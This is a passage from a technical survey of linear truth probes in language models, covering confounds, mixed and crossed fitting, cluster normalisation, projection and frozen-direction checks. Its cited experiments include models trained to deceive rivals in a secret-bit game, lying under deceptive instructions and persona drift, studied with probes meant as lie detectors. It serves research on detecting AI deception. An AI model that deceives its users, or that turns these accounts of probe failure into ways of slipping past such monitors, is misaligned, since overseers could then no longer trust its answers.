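The most important limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so a probe might read a copy of that number instead of what the model has judged to be true. In another version of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two queue lengths. The mixed probe for an instructed Gemma model was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay suggests that the probe was not just reading a copied number. But no model reliably deceived rivals in this version of the game, so it does not reproduce the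 main result.

Two labels can also agree only part of the time, as when researchers use an instruction to be honest or to deceive as the label for lying. If each instruction is equally common, the share of trials in which the instruction label matches actual lying is

½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

In one test on rival trials, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the instruction label matched the lie label in 78.5% of trials. A researcher can calculate this share before training a probe. The closer it is to 100%, the fewer trials can show whether the probe detects lies or instructions.

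### Frozen and refitted probes

Jayabahu tested 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals on the same Llama-3.1-8B weights. A probe trained on ally trials under one version, then frozen, had an AUROC for truth between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the other 14. Probes refitted on each version's ally trials had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000.

Under one version, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. A researcher who had only the refitted probe might conclude that this wording made the model hide the truth. But the truth was still readable along the frozen probe's direction, which came from another prompt. The two probes ranked the rival trials in nearly opposite orders, so perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials does not guarantee that a probe will track truth on rival trials.

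Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the game with a stated bit to the queues, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in the reward-trained Gemma model. Probes refitted on the queues reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether the old direction still works, while a refitted probe tests whether any direction works, so neither result can replace the other.

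### Quirky models

An earlier experiment with a similar design gave a more encouraging result. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when Bob appeared. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high and the other digits are correct. In another, he thinks a region's largest city is its capital. The group trained 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

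Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They point out that in Alice's prompts the correct answer is always the answer the model gives, so this training data can't distinguish the two either. Yet the best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between a probe trained to predict Bob's answers (average AUROC 0.53) and one trained and tested on Alice's prompts (0.89), which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85. When they trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the method still recovered 75% of the gap.

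Much of the difference from Jayabahu's result comes from the choice of layer. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on Alice's prompts, usually in the middle of the model. In later layers, their probes sometimes tracked the model's output instead of the correct answer. Jayabahu's main figures come from the final layer, and the ally-fitted probes that failed there had tracked the truth perfectly at earlier layers. In one Gemma run, the AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and to 0.000 from layer 29 onwards. Both results are consistent with a model that works out the correct answer in earlier layers and prepares its actual answer in later ones.

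How reliably a model deceives may also matter. In all of Jayabahu's models that were truthful to at least 98% of allies and deceived at least 99% of rivals, the final-layer probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.056 or less. During training, when one Llama model was lying to rivals 53% of the time, the same kind of probe still scored 1.000. The quirky models had not always fully learned to tell Alice's prompts from Bob's, so their late layers may have contained a weaker signal for the false answer.

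The source of the false answer differs as well. In the secret-bit game, the model has to know the bit to reverse it. Bob's errors follow separate rules, and a model can check whether a city is the largest in its region without considering whether it is the capital. The prescribed answer may therefore lie along different directions in the two designs. Nobody has varied the source of the false answer while holding the layer and the reliability constant.

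Untruthful contexts helped Jayabahu's probes but harmed the unsupervised methods in the quirky models. CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when its training data consisted of Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when the data included every question from both characters. The top principal component fell from 54% to 36%. Mixed data can separate truth from the prescribed answer only if the researcher supplies labels. Without labels, the mixture only adds variation between Alice and Bob, which can interact with the answer like any other distractor.

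Pooling over varied prompts had a similar effect. Mallen and colleagues replaced one prompt template with a mixture of at least ten on models built from Mistral 7B. The share that CCS recovered dropped from 67% to −1%, and the share that the top component recovered dropped from 59% to 6%. Logistic regression on the pairs dropped only from 87% to 83%. When every template ended with the same question about whether the statement was correct, CCS recovered 52% and the top component 64%. A likely reason is that the answer word's effect differed between templates, and a common ending would make those effects more alike.

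### When a truth direction should follow the text

Following the text is sometimes correct. "The children are wet" has no truth value until the context establishes which children it refers to. Text can also supply evidence, as when a reliable report describes an event that occurred after the model's training. A truth direction should respond to text that changes what a sentence refers to or gives a reason to believe it, but not to text that only changes which answer someone wants or expects.

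In some of the quirky datasets, the correct label depends on how the question is worded. The dataset about capitals asks whether Bob thinks a city is the capital of its region. If Bob believes that the largest city is always the capital, his geographically "wrong" label is the correct answer. A probe that tracks the actual capital therefore gives the wrong answer when Bob is mistaken.

The right target also depends on what the probe is for. A researcher checking a summary against a document needs to know what the document supports, even if the document is wrong. Detecting lies about the world requires the model's default belief instead, so a probe for that purpose should not depend on the document.

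In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how truth directions respond to earlier statements. Each item has a hypothesis and one or more premises that support or contradict it. The items come from EntailmentBank, which uses school-level science facts that the model may already know, and SNLI, which uses descriptions of pictures that the model cannot see. The prompt labels each premise correct or incorrect, and the probe then estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true.

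The table gives the average probabilities for logistic regression on Llama 2 7B, at the layer where each probe was most accurate:

| Dataset and training prompts | Supporting premise, called correct | Supporting premise, called incorrect | No premise | Contradicting premise, called incorrect | Contradicting premise, called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
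| EntailmentBank, with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| SNLI, without premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| SNLI, with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The first row shows that a direction can respond to context even if its training prompts contained none. On EntailmentBank, calling a supporting premise incorrect removes most of the premise's effect. The remaining effect could be reasonable, because the model may represent the premise as true whatever the prompt claims.

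That defence doesn't work for SNLI, where the model has no independent knowledge of the picture. If the prompt rejects the description "Four children are playing in some water", there is little reason to believe that the children are wet. Yet rejecting the supporting descriptions lowers the average probability only from 0.90 to 0.81, and in the row above it raises the probability slightly. These probes respond mostly to what the premise mentions and much less to whether the prompt accepts it. The training prompts with premises always called them correct, so they did not require the probe to distinguish accepted premises from those merely mentioned.

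Irrelevant text also changed the probes' outputs. For the EntailmentBank probe trained without premises, replacing the premise with random characters changed the probability 1.04 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise changed it 0.90 times as much. Training with premises reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. The measure counts changes in either direction, so some of the effect may be noise, but a good truth probe should hardly respond to random characters.

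Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the direction when it draws inferences. In Llama 2 13B, they moved the activations of correct premises towards "false" and measured the effect on the hypotheses that followed. The probability of supported hypotheses fell by at most about ten percentage points, and that of contradicted hypotheses rose. The direction therefore has some causal role in how the truth of one sentence affects the model's assessment of the next. The effect was small, which suggests that much of the inference does not depend on this direction, or that the direction captures only part of the relevant feature.

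A change of context can reverse a probe's ranking of true and false answers even when the facts stay the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on answers to simple factual questions in Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%, and the probe began to rank false answers above true ones, apparently because it had learned which answer was appropriate in context.

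Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, labelled by what was actually true. This was mixed fitting again, and it produced a probe that was reliable on opposite day. They next replayed a conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The new probe still worked on general science questions, but it ranked false answers about chakras above true ones. Mixed fitting had ruled out that the probe tracked the answer the prompt prescribed, but not that it tracked the views of the character the model was playing, because the training data contained no such character.

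A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the probe's scores. Neither the story nor the conversation gives a good reason to revise a belief about the world, so neither should change scores along a truth direction. The story's smaller effect fits the role-play explanation that Lampinen and colleagues also give for the debate about consciousness, because the model itself appears to have made the claims in the conversation, whereas the story is plainly fiction. The researchers found similar but weaker changes in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and little change in the 4-billion-parameter one.

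### How a truth feature can arise from prediction

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model trained only to predict text would represent truth. They propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so detecting one false claim helps a model predict that more will follow.

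They built a toy version of this situation. Each training text has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, like "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability *ρ* both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the model can tell from the first attribute whether the text is a true one, it can predict the second better. With very many possible attributes, the average saving is

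−*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

bits per text. This is 1 bit when half of the texts are true but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even that small benefit was enough for a one-layer transformer to learn to distinguish true texts from false ones. Trained on texts that were 99% true, it memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could not separate true from false texts until about 7,500 batches, when it suddenly became able to. At about the same time, the model began to assign a lower probability to the correct second attribute after a false first one.

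The mechanism compares what the model has memorised with what it reads. In a simplified version, the model adds contributions from the subject and the attribute. If the subject and attribute belong together, parts of the two contributions cancel, so the sum is a shorter vector than for a mismatch. The next step rescales every vector to the same length, which enlarges the remaining components more in true texts. This makes true and false texts linearly separable and the model's next prediction more confident after a true statement.

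The behavior of pretrained models fits the proposal. In Llama-3-8B, putting false sentences before a statement instead of true ones made the correct final word up to about 4.5 times less likely. Adding the difference between the average true and average false activations at layer 11 made the correct word more likely again.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used a corpus of news articles with labels for whether events are certain to have happened. About 2.1% of the events were "certainly false", and two such events appeared together in an article about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record how the article presents an event. An accurate report that a bill did not pass contains a "false" event, so the result may show only that denials cluster.

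The toy texts also alias truth with reliability. Apart from an occasional lucky guess, the first statement is true exactly when the second is, so "this statement is true" and "this text is reliable" are the same label. The feature helps the model predict what comes next. A true statement in an otherwise false text would separate the two labels, but the training data contains no such texts. If truth features in large models arise in the same way, they should respond to the reliability of the surrounding text as well as to the statement itself.

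The toy model also treats the attribute that appears most often with a subject as the true one, so a widespread misconception would count as true. The model has no logical relations between facts that could correct such an error. Ravfogel and colleagues present the mechanism as one possible route to a truth feature.

### Beliefs or simulated speakers

A base model is trained only to predict text, and it learns from writers who disagree. One objection to looking for its beliefs is that it has none of its own. On this view, the model estimates what kind of person is writing and predicts what that person would write next. A truth direction would then represent what a typical well-informed writer believes. Later training as an assistant would make one speaker the default without giving the model its own view of the world.

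In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reject the stronger claim that a system trained to predict sequences cannot have beliefs. They argue that prediction is the goal of training, and that having beliefs may be a means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth in some domains because doing so was useful. The toy model by Ravfogel's group is a small example of the same point, since its training never rewarded truth for its own sake. However, this argument shows only that a predictor could have beliefs.

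*Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes belief from imagining. Both represent the world, but a belief is supposed to be true, whereas something imagined can be false without being a mistake. The same distinction applies to simulated speakers. If a model represents a flat-earther's view that the Earth is flat, the representation is accurate as a description of that person. A representation would count as the model's own belief only if it were supposed to match the facts. Training on text corrects wrong predictions, including predictions about what mistaken people write.

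The same philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), had argued a year earlier in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that even if models have beliefs, existing methods are unlikely to find them. According to their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they tested CCS and a supervised probe on LLaMA 30B. Schouten and colleagues report that the probes did not generalise to negated statements, even when the training data included negations. Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection, which resembles Farquhar's, is that other properties, such as being commonly believed, can correlate with truth and be just as coherent.

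Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper proposes four requirements for a belief-like representation instead of a single test. The representation should be accurate, coherent and uniform across topics, and the model should use it to produce its output. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. The usual methods for measuring human beliefs, such as offering bets, do not help, because a model cannot receive a payout and may have no preference for money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking for a representation inside the model.

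Truth directions do well on accuracy but less well on the other requirements. The reversal on chakras counts against uniformity, since the same direction kept working on general science. The evidence that models use these directions is mixed. The modest causal effect in Llama 2 13B supports use, but when Jayabahu added the mixed-fit direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In a Qwen model, stronger steering made 57% of the answers truthful when the secret bit was 1, but simply steering the model to answer "1" would do the same. A direction can therefore be an excellent readout of the truth without being a good way to change what the model says.

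The quirky models test the simulated-speaker view more directly. Mallen and colleagues considered three possibilities before their experiments. Each character's knowledge might be readable only when that character is present. It might be readable everywhere. Or the model might have one central representation, of the truth or of a typical speaker's view, which it adjusts to fit the character. The successful transfer from Alice to Bob counts against the first possibility. But probes trained on Bob's answers also failed to switch to the model's correct output in Alice's prompts, so Bob's view seems to be present throughout as well. The transfer from Alice to Bob therefore does not show that the correct answers are the model's own belief.

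That result has a simpler explanation in some datasets. Bob's rule for sentence pairs, for instance, is to look for negation words, and a model can represent whether a sentence contains "not" without simulating Bob. A better test would give Bob errors that follow from a connected set of false beliefs and can't be predicted from the wording of the question alone. If his answers could then be decoded only in his own prompts, while the correct answers could be decoded in his prompts and in others, the model would be representing the truth differently from one character's opinion. The correct answers could still be those of a well-informed default speaker. To separate that speaker's view from the model's own, a researcher would need questions that the model can answer better than the people who wrote its training data.

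## Ways to remove or expose a surviving feature

How a researcher can correct for a surviving feature depends on what they know about it. If they can label it, they can balance it across true and false statements or subtract its direction. If they only suspect that it divides the data into groups, they can search for the groups and normalise each one separately. If they know nothing about it, they can still discard directions along which unrelated texts vary a lot. They can also test the finished direction against every feature they can name that it might follow instead of truth.

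### Crossing a known feature with truth

A crossed design contains every combination of truth and the rival. Suppose that truth adds a vector *v* to true texts and −*v* to false ones, and that the rival adds *u* where it is present and −*u* where it is absent. Their interaction adds *w* to true texts with the rival and false texts without it, and −*w* to the rest. The average activations are then

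| | Rival present | Rival absent |
|---|---|---|
| True | *v* + *u* + *w* | *v* − *u* − *w* |
| False | −*v* + *u* − *w* | −*v* − *u* + *w* |

With the rival present, the true average minus the false average is 2*v* + 2*w*, where *v* is the truth vector and *w* is the interaction between truth and the rival. With the rival absent, the difference is 2*v* − 2*w*. The mean of these two differences is 2*v*, which contains neither *w* nor the rival's own vector, *u*. If the data held only true texts with the rival and false texts without it, the difference would be 2*v* + 2*u*, and adding more such pairs would not separate *v* from *u*. Keeping the rival present in every text removes *u* but leaves *w*.

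The four groups can differ in size as long as each counts equally in the average. Suppose that truth and the rival agree in 90% of 1,000 texts. Subtracting the mean of all the false texts from the mean of all the true texts gives 2*v* + 1.6*u*, while averaging each of the four groups first gives 2*v*. The random error is then about 1.7 times that of a balanced dataset of the same size, because the two rare groups contain only 50 texts each.

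Mixed fitting in the secret-bit game and the retrained persona probe both use training data that include cases where the true answer differs from the one the prompt asks for. The researchers could create this conflict by writing it into the prompt. A model's opinion of its own answer is harder to vary independently of truth, because researchers cannot assign it.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, therefore built the four groups by selection. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered each of a set of maths problems and questions about film actors eight times. For each question, Lu kept one correct and one incorrect answer and asked the model to judge whether each was correct. Pairs stayed in the data only if the model gave "yes" or "no" a probability of at least 70% for both answers. The activations came from the end of the answer,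 before the request for a verdict.

The crossed average should give a direction for correctness that is independent of the model's verdict. Lu tested it on new answers where the two labels conflict, which were correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. When fitted and tested on the same subject, the direction ranked the correct answers higher in only one of eight combinations of model and subject. In the other seven, its AUROC was between 0.219 and 0.483. A direction fitted on maths and applied to films, or the reverse, had an AUROC between 0.167 and 0.441.

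The table suggests why a crossed direction can fail like this. Crossing removes the rival's contribution to the average, but it does not put the truth vector at right angles to the rival vector. The average gap between correct, rejected answers and wrong, endorsed ones is 2*v* − 2*u*. Scored along 2*v*, the gap is

4 × (*v*·*v* − *v*·*u*)

If *v* has length 1, *u* has length 3 and their cosine is 0.5, this is 4 × (1 − 1.5) = −2, so the wrong answers score higher on average. The estimate of *v* is correct, but a probe that uses it as weights still responds to the rival. To read truth without the rival, a researcher also has to remove the part of *v* that lies along *u*.

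### Why crossing does not protect methods that follow variance

Farquhar and colleagues used a crossed design in their "Banana" and "Shed" experiment. They assigned the words to reviews at random, so neither word was associated with positive sentiment, but the top principal component still tracked the words. Crossing makes a non-target feature's positive and negative contributions cancel in an average, but variance depends on their squares, which do not cancel. In the worked example with four features, balancing the distractor therefore leaves the interaction as the top component.

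A researcher who can label the distractor can remove its effect by normalising the texts with each distractor as a separate group. For texts with the first distractor, the yes-minus-no differences in the worked example are (2*a*, 6, 0, 3), where *a* is +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Their mean is (0, 6, 0, 3) when the answers are balanced within the group. For texts with the second distractor, the mean is (0, 6, 0, −3). Subtracting each group's own mean leaves (2*a*, 0, 0, 0) for every text, so the top component is truth. The answers must now be balanced within every group, which is a stricter requirement than before. If "yes" is correct for all the texts with one distractor, the subtraction removes truth from that group.

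### Projecting a known direction out

Projection removes a feature from a direction that the researcher has already extracted. If *d* is the extracted direction and *û* is the rival's direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected direction is

*d* − (*d*·*û*) *û*

Subtracting the vector's component along the rival direction *û* leaves a vector at right angles to *û*, so moving an activation along *û* no longer changes the score. In the experiment by Xenos and colleagues in which one topic dominated the training texts, this subtraction repaired the steering vector, but it required topic labels.

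The researcher also has to remove the right direction, which in the worked example is the interaction between the "Banana"/"Shed" feature and the answer word. The researcher can find it by taking the average normalised yes-minus-no difference for "Banana" pairs and subtracting the average for "Shed" pairs. Projecting out the difference between "Banana" texts and "Shed" texts achieves nothing, because that difference lies along another axis and was already removed when one half of each pair was subtracted from the other.

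Projection can also remove part of the target. If the truth vector and the rival vector have a cosine of 0.6, the corrected direction keeps only 80% of the truth vector's length and points 37 degrees away from it. This loss may be worthwhile for a probe, because the removed part could not distinguish truth from the rival. It matters more for steering, because the corrected vector no longer reproduces the model's own shift between false and true texts.

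Projection does more damage if the estimated direction of the rival feature also contains truth. When truth and the rival feature always agree in the data, the difference between texts with and without the rival feature is the same vector as the difference between true and false texts, so projecting one out of the other leaves nothing. Projection therefore cannot replace a crossed dataset, because estimating the rival feature's direction requires texts in which the two features disagree.

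### Normalising within clusters

*Cluster normalisation* is for a researcher who doesn't know what the distractor is but expects it to split the data into groups. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes the following steps:

1. Record the activation at the last token of both halves of each pair.
2. Average the two halves, which gives one vector per pair.
3. Group these averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and does not need to be told how many there are. The smallest permitted cluster has five pairs.
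4. Within each cluster, subtract the mean "yes" activation from the "yes" halves and the mean "no" activation from the "no" halves, and rescale both to unit variance.
5. Subtract the halves as usual and apply CCS or take the top principal component.

The second step keeps truth out of the clustering by averaging the two halves of each pair. In the worked example the halves are (*a*, 3, 2*h*, 1.5*h*) and (−*a*, −3, 2*h*, −1.5*h*), where *h* is the distractor, and their average is (0, 0, 2*h*, 0). Truth, the answer word and the interaction have opposite signs in the two halves, so they cancel. The clusters then depend only on the distractor, and normalising within them removes the interaction. If the algorithm clustered the difference vectors instead, it might put all the pairs with the answer "yes" into one cluster, and the fourth step would then remove truth.

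The probes in this experiment learned from 70% of the pairs and faced the other 30% with ordinary normalisation only. The researchers wanted a probe that works on new data, for which the old clusters may mean nothing. The accuracies for Mistral-7B were:

| Method | Distractor words | Alice's stated opinion | Professor prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top component, ordinary normalisation | 51% | 68% | 79% |
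| Top component, cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% | 79% |
| CCS, ordinary normalisation | 53% | 56% | 76% |
| CCS, cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% | 76% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94% | 85% | 81% |

Cluster normalisation recovers most of the performance lost to distractor words, though the top component remains 13 points below the supervised ceiling. As expected, a plot of the top three components shows that the first separates the two distractor words before normalisation and the two sentiments after it. The method also helped on prompts with distractor words in five other models.

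The result for Alice's opinion is harder to explain. The paper attributes the gain in CCS to removing her opinion from the data, but that should also have helped the top component, which improved by only one point. Some other effect of the procedure, such as rescaling each cluster separately, may have made the CCS loss easier to optimise.

The method hardly changes the accuracies on the professor prompts, because every prompt in that test mentions the same professor and there are no groups to find. More generally, a simulated speaker's belief about a statement reverses between the two halves of a contrast pair, just as the model's own knowledge does, so it disappears from the pair's average and cannot form a cluster. The paper states that its method does not distinguish knowledge from simulated knowledge. The method also leaves any interaction between truth and the distractor in place, so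 the truth signal may still point in a somewhat different direction in each cluster.

Real distractors may not form clusters. An answer's length and formality vary by degrees, so an algorithm that looks for dense regions may find one large region or split the range at arbitrary points. Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on some of their datasets with imbalanced answers or competing features, and report that it did not meaningfully change their conclusions about how hard those datasets are.

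### Shah's objection to further normalisation

Normalising within groups may remove one unwanted interaction, but Rohin Shah doubted that normalising within ever finer groups could safely remove them all. He was commenting in the online discussion of the "Banana" experiment, where truth is itself an interaction because it depends on whether the answer word matches the review's sentiment. Shah did not see how more normalisation could remove the match with "Banana" without also putting the match with the sentiment at risk.

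Averaging the halves may not hide truth from the clustering. The average contains no information about which half is true, but it still contains the review, whose sentiment determines the correct answer. Suppose that the model represents sentiment with a strength of 2 along a fifth axis. Both halves then have the value 2*a* on that axis, and the average becomes (0, 0, 2*h*, 0, 2*a*). The pairs form four clusters, one for each combination of distractor and sentiment. Every pair in a cluster has the same correct answer, so normalisation within the cluster removes truth along with the distractor's interaction.

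If all the pairs form a single cluster, every interaction with the answer word survives subtracting the cluster mean. If each pair is its own cluster, the subtraction leaves zero. Some intermediate grouping removes the distractor and keeps truth, but finding it requires knowing which groups correspond to the correct answer. HDBSCAN groups pairs by density, which need not be related to truth.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* acknowledges its assumption that the average of a pair contains nothing related to knowledge, and says that this seems to hold in practice. Its results support the assumption for the datasets it used, since clustering the professor prompts did not lower the accuracy. The method probably succeeds with distractor words because they come at the very end of the text, where the researchers read the activation, and so dominate the average. The review's sentiment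 has to reach that position from earlier in the prompt. A researcher with a few labels can check whether the assumption fails by counting how often the correct answer in each cluster is "yes". A cluster where it nearly always is has probably lost its truth signal.

### Projection without labels for the unwanted feature

Xenos and colleagues also propose Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS, unrelated to contrast-consistent search), a correction for steering vectors that requires no labels for the unwanted feature. It does require texts for several concepts, labelled by concept. They assume that an incidental feature such as topic varies within many concepts, whereas the target concept's feature is prominent mainly in that concept's texts.

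The method first takes the mean activation for each concept and averages these means to get a common centre. For any direction, it can then calculate how far a concept's texts lie from the centre, as an average of squared distances. It scores each direction by

distance for the target − *r* × average distance for the other concepts

where *r* is a weight that the researcher sets. It keeps the *k* best directions at right angles to one another, which it can compute exactly, and projects the target's mean difference onto them. Everything outside those *k* directions disappears from the steering vector.

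In the experiment with skewed topics, the results on a scale from 0 to 2 were:

| Steering vector | Score, natural topics | Score, skewed topics | Cosine with the topic direction, skewed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target mean minus the common centre | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| The same vector after the label-free projection | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The skew reduced the label-free projection's score by only 12%, and the score came close to the 0.583 that the researchers got by deleting the known topic direction. The small cosine shows that the projection removed nearly all of the topic component without using any information about topics.

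The method worked because the other concepts' texts also varied in topic. Suppose that along the topic direction the target's average squared distance is 10 and the others' is 12. With *r* = 1, the direction scores −2 and the method discards it. If the others' average were only 0.5 because their texts hardly varied in topic, the direction would score 9.5 and the method would keep it as part of the concept. The method cannot distinguish the target concept from a feature that occurs only in the target's texts, so the choice of other concepts determines what it can remove. In a separate test, adding 5 to 10 other concepts gave most of the benefit, and the test score was lower with 50 than with 20.

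The method also needs feedback to set *k* and *r*. Xenos and colleagues chose them for each concept by trying different values and judging the steered text. Using the same values for every concept lowered the scores on this benchmark by 0.14 to 0.19. Similar tuning for a truth direction would require answers the researcher already knows to be true or false.

A further difficulty arises if the only two classes are true texts and false texts. The common centre then lies halfway between their means, so both means are equally far from it along every direction. With *r* = 1 these distances cancel, and the method compares only how widely each class spreads around its own mean. With this setting, the method still achieved a steering score of 89.3 out of 100 on TruthfulQA in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 84.8 for the ordinary difference of means. But that score measures whether answers are both truthful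 and informative, not whether the direction separates true statements from false ones.

Ensembling many probes likewise requires no knowledge of the rival, and it helped only in some of the tests by Canavan and colleagues.

### Scoring a frozen direction against rival labels

A correction may fail without lowering accuracy on ordinary data, so researchers need another way to detect a surviving non-target feature. As a sanity check, Farquhar and colleagues recommend planting a feature that is not knowledge and measuring how well the direction predicts it. In the "Banana" experiment, scoring the probes against the added word showed that many of them had found it. Chance accuracy on sentiment would not have distinguished these probes from ones that had found nothing.

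Part of this check works without truth labels, because the researcher knows which word they added to each text. If they added the words at random, a direction that follows truth should match the added word about half the time, whatever the correct answers are. A match rate close to 0% or 100% shows that the direction follows the added word instead.

With truth labels, the researcher can look separately at the items on which truth and the rival agree and those on which they disagree. For balanced answers, the expected accuracies are:

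| Feature that the direction follows | Truth and rival agree | Truth and rival disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 100% |
| The rival | 100% | 0% |
| Whether truth and the rival match | 50% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows look the same, so the researcher should also score the direction against a third label, which records whether the correct answer and the rival match. Without this label, a direction that perfectly tracks whether they match looks like noise.

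The direction has to stay frozen throughout, because a refitted one would not show which feature the original tracks. The sign and the layer also have to be fixed beforehand. A direction that tracks the rival feature gets every conflicting item wrong, so choosing the sign on those items would turn 0% accuracy into 100% and make the direction look like a perfect truth probe. For the layer, Lu averaged results over a fixed range, from 40% to 80% of the way through each model, instead of picking each model's best layer.

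One direction that Lu's study checked this way was the mean of correct answers minus the mean of incorrect answers, which ignores the model's verdicts. Each question supplied one correct and one incorrect answer, so this is an ordinary true-minus-false mean. When the direction was frozen and applied to the other subject, it tended in all eight tests to score wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers the model rejected. The AUROC for the model's verdict was between 0.567 and 0.874, so for correctness it was between 0.126 and 0.433.

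Several controls make a simpler explanation unlikely. Lu also fitted a crossed direction for the verdict, which predicted the verdict above chance in all eight transfers, while the crossed direction for correctness failed in all eight. The gap remained after adjusting for answer length and probability, and neither random directions nor shuffled labels reproduced it. The same pattern appeared on multiple-choice questions from two other benchmarks. In one control, however, two of the test sets contained only 13 and 4 correct answers that the model had rejected, which is too few to draw conclusions from.

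Whether this is a flaw depends on what the direction is used for. A lie detector should follow the model's belief, so a direction that follows the model's verdict may suit it. The direction is less useful to a researcher who wants correct answers to questions that people cannot check, because it repeats the model's mistakes. Lu adds that the verdict may reflect familiarity, fluency or commitment to an earlier answer rather than belief.

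Cross-rule transfer serves a similar purpose for steering vectors, because it applies an unchanged vector to problems whose correct answer differs from the one the vector promotes.

### What a passed check says about unknown rivals

Suppose a frozen direction classifies 95% of items correctly where the truth conflicts with Alice's opinion. Its classifications cannot simply repeat her opinion, or any other feature that differs from the truth on more than 5% of those items. The check excludes such features even if nobody has thought of them, but it does not rule out a feature that matched the truth on those items. For example, if Alice's opinion is the only thing that conflicts with the truth in the test items, the direction could still follow what the model would say in character, because no item puts the model in character.

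Varied test items are more useful than a large number of similar ones. To estimate the remaining risk, a researcher can hold back one known rival feature, correct the direction for all the others, confirm that it passes the tests for them, and then test it on the one held back. In the persona experiments, for example, the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 passed the tests for likelihood, a stated belief and compliance, but failed when both answers came after a persona's prompt.

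Even known rival features are hard to test fully on the tasks that motivate unsupervised methods, because nobody has trustworthy labels for the items on which truth and the rival feature differ. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. They warn that in such applications an inadequate method may show no sign of failing until it fails catastrophically.
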